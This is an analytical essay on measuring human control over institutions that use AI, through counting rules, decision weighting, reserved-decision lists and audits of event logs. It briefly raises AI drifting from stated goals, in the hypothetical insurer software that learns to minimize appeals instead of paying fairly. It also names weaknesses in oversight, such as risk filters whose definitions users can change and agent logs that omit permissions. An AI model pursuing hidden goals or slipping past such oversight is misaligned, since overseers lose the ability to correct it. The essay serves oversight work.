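Counting both an owner and her firm also double-counts power under any theory of agency. An owner's power over the outside world consists largely of what she can make her firm do. If she fully controls a firm with outward power of 100, adding her 100 to the firm's 100 gives 200, though only 100 reaches anyone outside. Stacked holding companies, like the Van Sweringen brothers', inflate the total further. If three holding companies stand above one railroad with outward power of 100, an assessor who counts the owner, each holding company and the railroad will record 500.

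Leaving the firm out causes the opposite error when people control little of it. If they steer 20 of its 100 units of power, the other 80 go uncounted, even though all 100 affect people outside the firm. An assessor should therefore record the firm's power but not add it to the owner's.

Treating AI as another holder of power makes double counting even easier. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues map how power flows among four "societal actors": people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They include the state and enterprises because of their position and effects, whether or not they have any human qualities, so they avoid calling institutional power human. But when an insurer's software denies a claim, that power could belong under enterprises or under AI, and an assessor adding up the power on the map would count it twice by listing it under both.

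### Four ways to count

Suppose a firm has outward power of 100, in whatever unit suits its business, and human control of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are at least four ways to count this firm. The table also applies them to the hypothetical insurer, with outward power measured in dollars paid and human control measured by the signed share (the fraction of decisions that a person individually approves).

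| Counting rule | Firm with power 100 and control 0.2 | Hypothetical insurer, Year 1 | Hypothetical insurer, Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Institution in full | 100 | 2 billion dollars | 6 billion dollars |
| Institution as a channel | 20 | 2 billion dollars | 1.2 billion dollars |
| Side by side | 100 and 0.2 | 2 billion dollars and 1.0 | 6 billion dollars and 0.2 |

The people-only rule counts what individuals themselves hold, such as votes, savings and the ability to refuse work. It assigns no influence to the firm, so it can't count the firm's power twice. But it treats a serving chief executive as no more powerful than a retired one with the same savings, and it would show no change at the hypothetical insurer if software took over every claim.

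Counting the institution in full is a good way to measure its outward power. But calling the result human influence is a mistake, because the figure would still be 100 if human control fell to zero. Doing so also risks counting the same influence twice if the owners are added to the total.

The channel rule counts the firm's power as people's only as far as they steer it, so it multiplies 100 by 0.2 to get 20 units. This comes closest to what most people mean by human influence, but it assumes that power is spread evenly over decisions. If people make one decision in five, and those decisions involve 90 percent of the money, they steer 90 units rather than 20.

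Growth can also hide a loss of control under the channel rule. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's payments had grown to 10 billion dollars instead of 6 billion, with people still signing a fifth of claims. An assessor using the rule would credit people with 2 billion dollars, the same as in Year 1, and report no change, even though four in five claims take effect without a person's signature.

Reporting power and control side by side, without adding or multiplying them, avoids this problem, but it often can't rank two institutions. A firm with power 100 and control 0.2 has more power and less control than a firm with power 40 and control 0.6, and the rule doesn't determine which should worry a regulator more. Readers who want a ranking will probably combine the figures in their own way.

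Both the channel rule and the side-by-side rule depend on the estimate of human control, and the signed share is a crude substitute for it. At the hypothetical insurer, the signed share of 0.2 overstates human control if the people who sign would approve anything, and understates it if managers steer the unsigned claims by writing good rules and checking their effects.

### Hard cases

A charitable trust might have a founder who died a century ago and a deed that requires it to support one hospital forever. The trustees choose the investments but can't change the purpose. List distinguishes among people who enact a group's decisions, people who authorize them, and people who designed the organization. The founder designed the trust, but she can't reconsider its purpose if the hospital becomes useless. The channel rule should therefore credit only the living trustees, and only for their limited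 control over the investments.

A trust that does exactly what its founder wanted is still uncontrolled if she can no longer use its power to protect anyone's interests, including her own. Software that faithfully applies rules whose authors have left is also uncontrolled if nobody remaining can change those rules. Courts in many countries can revise a charity's purpose once nobody can carry it out. This is human control from outside the institution, and an assessor should record it separately from control by people inside.

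Human control can be low even in an institution without computers. In a hypothetical pension office in 1900, clerks look up each applicant's age and years of service in a printed table and pay the amount listed. People sign every decision, but a clerk who thinks the table is unfair applies it anyway, so the clerks' control over payments might be no higher than 0.2. An assessor who looked only at signatures would record 1.0. The minister who approves the table may have much more control, so the assessment also depends on whether the assessor counts him as part of the institution.

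Philosophers are still working out how far such an organization resembles an AI system. Kendy Hess gave a keynote called "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology" at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 Oxford workshop held by the Institute for Ethics in AI. The resemblance is weakest in an emergency. If the ministry told the clerks to stop paying widows, some of them might refuse, whereas software would normally apply the new table at once. An assessor who studies only ordinary decisions will miss the control people keep through their ability to refuse, so recording how many people would have to go along with an extraordinary order is useful.

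A company with no human members is the clearest problem for counting institutions in full. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allows one. A person forms a limited liability company as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to act on the output of software, and then withdraws. Under a model statute that many states have drawn on, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement can override.

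Critics disagree about whether the law allows this and what would happen if it did. Matthew Scherer argued that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts wouldn't accept the maneuver. Lynn LoPucki thought it would work, and worried that companies without human controllers would be especially useful for crime. Whether it works may also depend on the state.

If such a company had outward power of 100, counting it in full would record 100 units of human influence with no human inside. The channel rule would record zero, and the side-by-side rule would record both 100 and zero, which is the most informative result. The legal dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem, because a company could reach nearly the same outcome without a loophole. Its founder could remain as the sole member and never look at what the software does. The company would then formally have a human member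 but almost no human control, so the register of members isn't reliable evidence of control.

Counting signed decisions can also understate human control when a firm's AI does exactly what its owner wants. The share of decisions she signs is zero, but her control may be close to 1.0. She controls the firm if she can see what the AI is doing and it follows new instructions, but not if it would keep pursuing a goal she gave it years ago against her wishes. The firm makes the same decisions in both cases while she is satisfied, so an assessor needs to find an occasion when she changed an instruction, or ask her to change one.

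Even if the owner's control is real, only one person holds it. A cooperative whose 500 members decide everything by vote could have the same outward power of 100 and the same human control of 1.0. The side-by-side figures and the channel rule's total would be the same for both institutions, though the owner can do far more alone than any member of the cooperative can. An assessor should therefore also report how many people share the control.

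### Choosing a rule for each purpose

| Purpose | Rule to use |
|---|---|
| Judging what an institution can do to outsiders, as when a regulator grants a license | Institution in full, labeled as the institution's own power |
| Estimating how much influence particular people have through an institution | Institution as a channel, crediting each unit of power only once |
| Finding out what people could still do without the institution's cooperation | People only |
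| Following one institution over several years | Side by side, with the number of people who share the control |

Assigning responsibility for a harm is a different task, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have made up for this, and needn't have excused its directors or managers. An assessor can therefore hold both the company and its people responsible without double counting.

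List would also require powerful organizations to be fit to be held responsible before they operate in high-stakes settings, meaning they can make moral judgments about their choices, have the information to do so, and control what they choose. An automated firm might meet those conditions even if no person inside it had much control. Passing List's test would make the firm answerable for its decisions without making them human decisions, so a regulator who cares about both responsibility and human control needs to check for each.

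When an assessor doesn't know how others will use the figures, the side-by-side rule is the safest choice because readers can work out the other results from it. If the assessor reports power of 100 and human control of 0.2, readers can see the institution's full power and estimate that people steer 20 units of it. The figure 20 alone could describe either a firm with power 100 that its people barely steer or a firm with power 20 that they run completely.

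## Choosing which decisions and which people to count

A human control figure of 0.2 depends on choices that an assessor makes before measuring anything: where the institution ends, which of its decisions to include, how much weight to give each one, and who counts as having made it. In Year 3, people at the hypothetical insurer decide 20 percent of claims by number but 60 percent by dollar value. Assessors should write these choices down before they see the data, because afterward it's easy to find a good reason for whichever version looks better.

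### Where the institution ends

Many institutions buy part of their decision-making from a supplier, which may own the model, employ the reviewers or run the whole process. An assessor who looks only at the institution's own staff and software would miss these outsourced decisions. A better count includes every decision that takes effect in the institution's name and records whether someone inside the institution, someone at a supplier, or nobody could have changed it.

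Suppose a supplier employs 60 of the 100 people who sign the hypothetical insurer's claims. If each person signs 6,000 a year, the insurer's own staff sign 8 percent of all claims and the supplier's staff sign 12 percent, for a total of 20 percent. The assessor should report the two shares separately, because human control concerns people inside the institution, and the insurer may not know how the supplier trains its reviewers or whether it pays them by the file. If the supplier ran the whole process, the share signed inside the insurer would be zero, even if someone at the supplier read every claim.

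The boundary is harder to draw when a supplier provides only a score and the institution's staff make the final choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit information agency SCHUFA. According to a case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by the law firm TLT, explains that the bank rejected applicants with poor SCHUFA scores "in almost all cases" and wouldn't have had the information needed to explain a score.

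The bank's lack of information is better evidence that the supplier is making the decisions than how often the bank follows the supplier's scores. A bank might follow nearly every score because the scores are good. But staff who don't know how a score was produced, and have little else to go on, can't tell a good score from a bad one. The assessor should then attribute the decision to the supplier, even though the bank's staff sent the letter.

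Legal responsibility may still rest with the institution. TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA guidelines* describes draft European Banking Authority guidelines that would keep financial firms fully responsible for the functions they outsource and bar them from becoming "empty shell" institutions. The drafts don't cover information technology services, which fall under a separate EU law. A contract that assigns responsibility to the institution isn't evidence of human control.

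The supplier's engineers shouldn't count as the institution's human decision-makers either. If ten insurers buy the same model and each counts the 30 engineers who built it, the ten assessments will add up to 300 people when there are only 30. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, excludes designers for another reason. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it says that people design a system long before it makes any real decisions, so their work can't directly alter a specific outcome.

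### Cases, rules and goals

The ICO's reasoning holds for individual cases but not for the rules used to decide them, because designers clearly influence those rules. An assessor should therefore distinguish three levels of decision.

| Level | Example at the hypothetical insurer | Human involvement in Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cases | Whether to pay for one flooded kitchen | People sign 20 percent of claims |
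| Rules | Which kinds of water damage to cover | The board votes on all 12 changes, and people drafted three |
| Goals | Whether to favor fast payment or low costs | The yearly figures don't show this |

Counting at different levels can lead to opposite answers. One rule change at the hypothetical insurer can settle all 2,400,000 unsigned claims, 400 times as many as a claims clerk signs in a year. Most of those claims might have come out the same way under the old rule, so a fairer comparison counts only the claims whose outcome changes. If the new rule changes the outcome of 1 percent of them, that is 24,000 claims, still four times as many as the clerk could change by reversing every recommendation she sees. A board that sets the rules itself may therefore control more than any clerk, but a board that only approves drafts adds nothing to human control over those claims.

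Some rules give the people who set them more control over individual cases than others do. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept, so a machine that rejects a card is applying a person's decision. But when a lettings platform analyzes someone's rental history and behavior to decide whether she may rent an expensive property, the system makes the decision. Similarly, a board that votes to pay every claim under 500 dollars that has a receipt has decided those claims itself, while a board that votes to pay whatever a fraud model rates as low risk has left most of the deciding to the model. An assessor can test how much the directors' rule decides by giving them 20 old claims and asking what the rule would do with each.

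People's share of decisions can differ between levels, as Anthropic found in a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

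Those two numbers don't determine the overall human share, which also depends on how many decisions of each kind are counted. If a session contains five planning decisions and five execution decisions, the person makes 45 percent of the total. If it contains five planning decisions and 45 execution decisions, the person makes 25 percent, even though their share of each kind is unchanged. An assessor who counts both kinds together can therefore lower the human share just by splitting execution into more decisions.

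The study is weaker evidence about whole institutions. It excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, and its classifications depend on a model's interpretation of the transcripts. The planning decisions it counts also concern one task at a time, and the people who make them may have had no say in the company's purpose.

People can lose control over goals without noticing. Pistillo and colleagues find that AI companies have handed AI less of this high-level decision-making than of other work, but warn that staff may lose track of which goals the AI is pursuing once it sets research priorities. They also expect flaws to be harder to spot in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks. An institution's written goal can stay the same while the goal it pursues changes. For instance, the hypothetical insurer might aim to pay claims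 fairly while its software learns to minimize appeals. An assessor should therefore check both the board's written goals and what developers trained the software to achieve.

### How much each decision should count

Within a level, counting every decision equally is simple but can mislead. In Year 3 at the hypothetical insurer, people sign a fifth of the claims. Those claims average 6,000 dollars, while the unsigned ones average 1,000, so the signed fifth accounts for 3.6 billion of the 6 billion dollars paid, or 60 percent.

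This also changes the comparison with Year 1. The earlier estimate that people steer 1.2 billion dollars of payments assumed every claim was for the average amount. With the actual amounts, the payments that people sign for rose from 2 billion to 3.6 billion dollars instead of falling, though their share of all payments fell from 100 to 60 percent.

Weighting decisions by the amount the insurer pays makes sense for an owner or a regulator worried about solvency. It works badly for anyone worried about claimants, because the insurer pays nothing on a claim it denies, so every denial gets a weight of zero. Weighting by the amount claimed fixes this.

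Unfavorable decisions deserve particular attention because people may be least involved in them. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports on employers that use automated recruitment tools to score applicants. Most thought the tools only supported managers' decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers chose among the high scorers and the software in effect rejected everyone else, so an assessor who looked only at the people hired would have found only human decisions.

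Weighting decisions by the people they affect takes into account what the decisions do to those people. Suppose 300,000 of the hypothetical insurer's claimants would lose their homes or go without treatment if it denied their claims, and a person signs the decision on 30,000 of those claims.

| Weight | Signed by a person | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 600,000 | 3,000,000 | 20 percent |
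| Dollars paid | 3.6 billion | 6 billion | 60 percent |
| Claimants facing severe harm | 30,000 | 300,000 | 10 percent |

An institution often can't tell in advance who faces severe harm. In that case, the ICO advises applying the legal safeguards to every decision of the same kind, unless the institution can confidently distinguish the people it will seriously affect from the rest. An assessor can similarly treat all claims of a risky type, such as those for medical treatment, as serious.

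Reversibility is harder to turn into a weight, because it has no natural unit. The hypothetical insurer can make up an underpayment next month, but it can't undo the harm to a patient who went without surgery. Many decisions are reversible only if somebody notices the mistake, and an appeals process can correct only the decisions that people appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement while a decision is being made from human intervention, in which a person reviews an automated decision afterward. If claimants appealed 1 percent of the unsigned claims, people would review 24,000 more cases, but only after the decisions took effect. The assessment therefore needs separate lines for appeals and for decisions that are hard to reverse.

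Averaging the weights would be a mistake because the mean of 20, 60 and 10 percent, which is 30 percent, isn't the human share of anything.

### Who counts as a human decision-maker

To count as a human decision-maker, a person must have authority, information and time, and must face no penalty for disagreeing with the software. Someone who loses pay each time she overrules the software has a good reason not to use her authority to change its decisions.

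Legal tests cover these conditions unevenly. The ICO's draft guidance expects a reviewer to have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, to understand the system's logic and limits, and to consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. California's privacy rules, as the National Law Review summarizes them, require a person who can interpret the software's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. Neither list sets a minimum review time or mentions penalties for reviewers who override a decision. In 2019, however, the ICO wrote that reviewers should be confident they would not suffer for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

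The table applies all four conditions to three people who might work at the hypothetical insurer.

| Condition | Clerk | Manager of 20 clerks | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change any claim she signs | Can reopen any claim her team signs | Has one of five votes on rules |
| Information | Full claim file | Weekly totals, plus the files she opens | Summary written by the software that drafted the rule |
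| Time | 16 minutes per claim | Ten claims a week | One day per rule change |
| No penalty | Loses her bonus if she often disagrees | Yes | Yes |

The clerk fails because of the bonus. Without it, she would qualify as the decision-maker on some of her claims. At half an hour each, she can properly judge 3,200 of the 6,000 claims she signs, but she would still sign the other 2,800 without a real look. The hypothetical insurer's count of 100 human decision-makers depends on its claims staff facing no such penalty, and an assessor would have to check that.

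The manager outranks the clerk but decides far fewer claims. She can examine about 500 a year, while her team signs 120,000. The director has time and nothing to fear, but everything he knows about a draft comes from the software that wrote it. He would qualify at the level of rules if someone independent tested the draft on old claims and showed him the results. He still couldn't change the decision alone, because he shares it with four colleagues.

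The assessor therefore has to judge whether a particular person counts for a particular kind of decision, and can't rely on her job title. It helps to ask whether she has ever changed such a decision, whether the change lasted, and what happened to the last colleague who disagreed often.

Whether spot checks count as human control also depends on whether the control is over individual decisions or over rules. The ICO doesn't count occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement, because unchecked decisions get none. That's the right standard for a claimant who wants a person to consider her case. But if a rule goes wrong in one claim in 100, a manager who reads 500 randomly chosen unsigned claims a year would expect to come across about five of the errors. If she can recognize them and get the rule changed, her spot checks give people real control over rules, even though the signed share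 stays at 20 percent.

### Lists of decisions reserved for people

Many institutions would rather list the decisions that people must make than count all the others. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies publish such a list, including decisions like approving a large training run or weakening the oversight of AI agents. They report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

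*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) offers four grounds for dividing decisions between people and AI: whether the situation is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is, and how many solutions are possible. The paper proposes letting AI inspect the paint on car parts, because the task is routine and mistakes do little harm, and having a person check its work when a new part arrives. Choosing the site of a new factory is rare and costly to get wrong, so people would share that decision with AI, which would screen possible locations. This position paper illustrates its idea with these two cases but doesn't test it. The factory example also shows a weakness of reserving only the final choice for people, because the software that screens the locations controls which ones they can choose from.

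Marx and colleagues also suggest that systems should occasionally return even fully automatable tasks to people, so that people keep the skills to step in. A list of decisions chosen only by severity would leave those tasks out.

A good entry describes a decision by its effect. "The board approves changes to the claims rules" doesn't cover a supplier's model update that changes payments without touching any rule. If such an update cut payments on the hypothetical insurer's unsigned claims by 1 percent, claimants would lose 24 million dollars a year and the board would have nothing to vote on. A better entry would reserve for the board any change, from any source, that is likely to alter payments by more than 5 million dollars a year. It should also specify what information the directors must have and what happens if they don't decide in time, because nobody has to decide if silence counts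 as approval.

The list also has to include changes to the list, because staff who can reclassify a decision as routine could otherwise remove it without the board's knowledge. The automated filters AI companies use to block high-risk actions have a similar weakness. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these filters stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the definitions.

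A badly chosen list can hide a loss of control. Suppose the hypothetical insurer reserved 40 kinds of decision for people in Year 1 and ten in Year 3. If people made every reserved decision in both years, the insurer could truthfully report 100 percent each time. Measured against the Year 1 list, however, the share may have fallen to 25 percent. An assessor should apply the oldest available list to every later year and list new kinds of decision separately.

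Even an unchanged list can omit what matters most. Pistillo and colleagues examined a taxonomy of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization. It includes choosing which experiment to run next but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. To find such gaps, an assessor can pick the ten events of the past year that most affected people outside the institution, trace each to the decisions behind it, and check whether those decisions were on the list. The search should include decisions not to act, such as leaving the claims software running after complaints rose, which rarely appear on a list of things that need approval.

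## Estimating from decision logs how many decisions AI makes

After choosing which decisions to count, an assessor has to find out who or what made each one. Large institutions often already have the evidence, because their software writes a time-stamped entry whenever a claim, order or application moves forward. But a decision recorded under an employee's name may have been made by a script that ran overnight on her account.

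### What an event log contains

Software engineers call this kind of record an event log. Five lines from the hypothetical insurer's log might look like this.

| Case | Activity | Time | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 101 | Receive claim | 09:00:00 | Web portal |
| Claim 101 | Recommend denial | 09:00:04 | Claims model |
| Claim 102 | Receive claim | 09:01:00 | Web portal |
| Claim 102 | Pay claim | 09:01:03 | Claims model |
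| Claim 101 | Deny claim | 09:16:20 | Adjuster 27 |

The case is the claim, the activity is the step, and the resource is the person or system that carried it out. An adjuster apparently denied claim 101 about 16 minutes after a model recommended denial, while the model paid claim 102 by itself in three seconds.

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines an event as a tuple (c, a, t, d₁, …, dₘ), where c is the case, a the activity, t the time, and each d a further attribute. A trace is the sequence of all events in one case, and a log is a collection of traces in which the same sequence can appear many times. The resource that performed the activity is only one of the further attributes, so a log can meet this definition without recording who acted. An assessor should first check whether the log has a resource column.

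Process mining uses such logs to reconstruct how work actually flows through an organization and compare it with the official procedure. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 40 vendors of process mining software and reports that many of the world's largest companies use it. An assessor may therefore be able to ask for an existing log instead of building one.

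The older standard format is eXtensible Event Stream (XES). Its publisher, the engineering association IEEE (2023), describes it as a grammar for a tag-based language, which lets different tools read the same log. Logs in this tradition assign each event to exactly one case, which works badly when one decision affects many things. Suppose an adjuster makes one decision to pay 40 claims from a flooded apartment building. The log has to record her decision 40 times if each claim is a case, but only once if the building is the case.

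The object-centric event log (OCEL) format avoids the choice by linking one event to any number of objects. Each link can also label the object's role, so a log could connect a denial to the adjuster as "approver" and to the model as "recommender". Berti and colleagues warn that forcing such data into single cases can mislead. The assessor still has to decide whether to count one human decision or 40 for the flooded building, but the count is no longer an accidental result of how the log is structured.

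### Inferring the rule behind a decision

Decision mining infers the rule behind a branch in a process, such as whether to pay or deny. The analyst puts each past case on one row with its data and its outcome, then usually fits a decision tree that predicts the outcome from the data. Trees are popular because people can read their rules.

Decision rules learned from a log can be readable and still be wrong. *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2021) tests three methods of learning such rules. In a simulated factory, a part passes if every measurement falls within the tolerance on its drawing. The simplest method predicted every outcome correctly, but its rule used fixed limits (a first measurement between 19.5 and 80.5, for example) instead of referring to the drawing, so it would fail as soon as the drawing changed.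 On a real log of loan applications, the three methods were 70 to 73 percent accurate, and their rules made little sense. For example, one method's only condition for accepting a loan was that the credit score and the monthly cost were different numbers.

Accuracy also means little when most cases take the same branch. At the hypothetical insurer, the rule "no claim goes to a person" is correct for 80 percent of claims but doesn't explain why the other 20 percent go to one.

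The branch that determines whether a claim goes to a person is probably the most useful one to mine. Suppose the board's written rule sends every claim above 5,000 dollars to an adjuster. If the mined rule has a threshold of 5,000 dollars until June and 8,000 afterward, somebody changed who decides without changing the written rule, and the assessor can ask who did it. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) presents a way to watch for such changes while a process is running, by monitoring the accuracy of the current rule, the data that appear in it, and how often cases take each branch. A drop in how often claims reach a person could alert the board well before the annual count.

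A rule mined from decision logs describes a pattern in the outcomes but doesn't identify who adopted the rule. It also can't show whether adjusters who nearly always follow the software's recommendations are just approving them automatically.

### Logs of AI agents

Ordinary claims software might write one log entry per step. An AI agent can write dozens for a single piece of work, and most of them aren't decisions in any useful sense. The platforms that engineers use to monitor agents also don't sort entries into the standard activity types that process mining needs, as Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Behavior Mining*. The team, mostly from the software company SAP, designed a data model that converts agent activity into XES logs, with separate event types for user requests, language model calls, tool use, and handoffs to other agents.

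They tried it on a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. Their log excerpt for an espresso order has four entries: the customer's request, the start of the ordering agent, a 0.7-second call to the model, and the use of a tool that processes the order. Only the tool use commits the shop to anything, so an assessor who counted every entry would record four decisions where a café owner would see one.

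Process mining of 371 cases showed that the ordering agent sometimes skipped calculating the total. For similar orders, the agent that made the drinks estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and did not in four. The method can therefore find departures from procedure, but these results do not show how common they are in business, because workshop participants generated the cases, the organizers deliberately induced some of the failures, and every agent ran on the same model.

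Vu and colleagues also observe that the prompts given to agents increasingly define how a process works in practice. A manager could change the rule for refunds by editing one sentence of a prompt, without changing the official procedure. An agent log therefore needs to record which versions of the prompt and the model produced each decision, or nobody will be able to tell when the rule changed.

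An assessor has to group fine-grained log entries before counting them. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a shared list of activities such as "request confirmation", and labels every turn from that list, which makes differently worded replies comparable. An assessor who used this technique to find decisions would also need to audit the labels, because the model would be determining what counts as a decision.

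Even very detailed agent logs may lack information the assessor needs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs generally capture inputs, outputs and timings well, but capture reasoning, permissions and interactions between agents less consistently. Missing permission records are a serious problem because the assessor has to know whether an agent was allowed to act alone or needed someone's approval. Missing records of handoffs between agents are nearly as serious. If a person instructs one agent and a third agent makes the resulting payment, an incomplete log can make it look as though no person was involved.

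Some newer designs try to fill these gaps. *AgentTrace* (2026), for example, describes a scheme for logging an agent's reasoning and context as well as its operations. Other tools reconstruct missing reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues caution that such reconstructions are inferences, further from the evidence than anything the agent produced, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as a record of why a decision happened.

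Most logging tools also run inside the agent's own software. Only a few combine that inside view with observations from outside, where the agent contacts other systems. An institution can often get an outside view easily. For example, every payment in the hypothetical insurer's bank records should match a decision in its log, and a payment without a match means a decision is missing from the log.

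### A procedure for counting

1. Define the decision event. For claims, this could be the entry that makes a payment or denial final, with exactly one per claim.
2. Extract every such event for the period, and compare the total with an independent record such as the bank's.
3. Separate human accounts from system accounts, using the list of accounts that the institution has issued.
4. Sort the decisions into the four classes in the table below.
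5. Audit a random sample to find out how often the account type is misleading.
6. Correct the count using the audit.
7. Report the result with an interval, along with the definition from step 1.

The table shows how step 4 might look at the hypothetical insurer before any audit. The insurer's log records 780,000 of the 3,000,000 decisions under human accounts. The split within each account type is invented for illustration.

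| Class | What the log shows | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A human account decides, with no AI output earlier in the case | 50,000 |
| Human after an AI recommendation | A human account decides, with AI output earlier in the case | 730,000 |
| AI with a human veto | A system account decides, and a person has a set time to stop it | 320,000 |
| AI alone | A system account decides, and the decision takes effect at once | 1,900,000 |

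The first two classes make up the signed share, and the last two make up the AI share of decisions (the fraction that take effect without a person deciding them). Claims that a person can veto belong in the AI share because they take effect unless someone intervenes. If a person vetoes one, she has made the decision, so the assessor should move it to the second class.

A good log also records whether anyone opened the file during the waiting period. If staff opened 3,200 of the 320,000 files, they could realistically have vetoed at most 1 percent of the decisions.

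"AI" is a loose label for the last two classes, because a system account may run either a learned model or a fixed rule, such as one written in 1998 to pay every claim under 50 dollars. In both cases, no person decides the individual claim, so both lower the signed share. To find out what AI in particular has changed, an assessor should split the system accounts again by type of software.

### Correcting the hypothetical insurer's count

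Taken at face value, the hypothetical insurer's log gives a signed share of 26 percent (780,000 of 3,000,000). That figure looks plausible, since it implies that each of the 100 staff decided 7,800 claims at a believable pace of about 12 minutes each.

An auditor then draws 390 of the 780,000 decisions at random and checks how each was made. She looks for signs of a person at work, such as an open file and a normal gap since the previous decision, and compares the times with the list of scheduled jobs. Batch scripts running on employees' accounts made 90 of the 390 decisions.

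Since the auditor examined one decision in 2,000, each examined decision represents 2,000 decisions in the log. The 300 genuine decisions therefore represent 600,000, and the 90 scripted ones 180,000. The corrected signed share is 600,000 out of 3,000,000, or 20 percent, and the AI share rises from 74 to 80 percent.

A different sample would have given a slightly different answer. The genuine fraction is p = 300/390, or about 0.769, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/390), or about 0.021. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 0.042. Human accounts hold 26 percent of all decisions, so the margin on the signed share is 0.26 × 0.042, or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 18.9 to 21.1 percent, or roughly 567,000 to 633,000 claims. Halving the margin would take four times as many audited decisions.

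This interval assumes that people made none of the decisions logged under system accounts, which the audit did not check. If people made a fraction q of those decisions, the signed share becomes 0.26p + 0.74q. If the auditor also draws 300 decisions from the system accounts and finds no human ones, the "rule of three" puts the 95 percent upper limit on q at about 3/300, or 1 percent. The system accounts could then still include up to 22,200 human decisions, which would add 0.74 percentage points to the signed share.

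The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the auditor couldn't tell who had made 20 of the 300 decisions she classed as human, the estimate could be as low as 18.7 percent even before allowing for sampling error. She should report such cases separately, because a bigger sample wouldn't resolve them.

How she draws the sample also matters, because scripts tend to cluster in a few accounts. If she had picked ten accounts and read 39 decisions from each, and every account was either all script or all human, she would have learned little more than from ten independent decisions. The margin would be nearly 7 percentage points instead of 1.1.

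An audited year isn't comparable with an unaudited one. If the log had also shown 26 percent last year, with the same scripts running, comparing last year's uncorrected 26 percent with this year's corrected 20 percent would show a loss of human control that never happened. The assessor should audit both years or compare the uncorrected figures. All of these figures weight every claim equally, which is only one possible choice.

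### Where logs mislead

An audit corrects for scripts running on human accounts, but other errors come from how people work. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts shouldn't treat event logs as neutral measurements, because software settings, employees' workarounds, incentives and missing documentation all shape them. The same label can mean routine progress in one organization and a rule violation in another. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure how large these errors are. The signs below are therefore reasons to ask further questions and don't prove that anything is wrong.

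| Failure | Sign to look for | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff share a log-in | One account works 20 hours a day, or in two cities at once | Hides how many people decide and how long each one has |
| People decide in conversation | Many entries appear just after a regular meeting, and nobody opened the files | Credits whoever typed the entry, or a system account |
| Staff use AI outside the official system | Written reasons suddenly become longer and more alike | Puts AI-assisted decisions under "human alone" |
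| One decision becomes several entries | Entries per claim rise while the number of claims doesn't | Can move the signed share in either direction |

Human decisions that are logged under system accounts were most likely made in conversation. Suppose a manager at the hypothetical insurer suspects a repair firm of fraud and tells an engineer to block its invoices. The software then denies 400 claims. The log shows 400 decisions by a system account, although a person made one decision that settled all of them. The signed share correctly excludes these claims, because nobody approved them individually, but the assessor should record the manager's instruction as a human decision about rules.

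Unofficial AI use is harder to detect. An adjuster who describes a claim to a chatbot on her own phone leaves no trace in the insurer's records. She still signs the decision, so the signed share stays the same, but the distinction between "human alone" and "human after an AI recommendation" becomes unreliable. Asking staff anonymously will probably reveal more than the log, as long as an honest answer can't get anyone into trouble.

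Splitting one decision into several log entries can greatly change the result. If the hypothetical insurer's software starts logging five entries for each unsigned claim, the log will contain 12,000,000 automated entries and 600,000 human ones, and the signed share will appear to fall below 5 percent. If instead the insurer makes adjusters click "approve" on three screens per claim, it can report 1,800,000 human approvals out of 4,200,000 entries, or 43 percent. People decide the same 600,000 claims in both cases. Setting a rule in advance that each claim counts as one decision prevents both errors.

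Better logging can also harm the staff. A log that shows an adjuster spent 16 minutes on a file also shows when she took a break and how she compares with her colleagues. If managers use it to rank people, adjusters will learn to leave files open while they do something else, and the log will no longer be good evidence of attention. Vu and colleagues recommend policies that limit how much personal data such logs hold.

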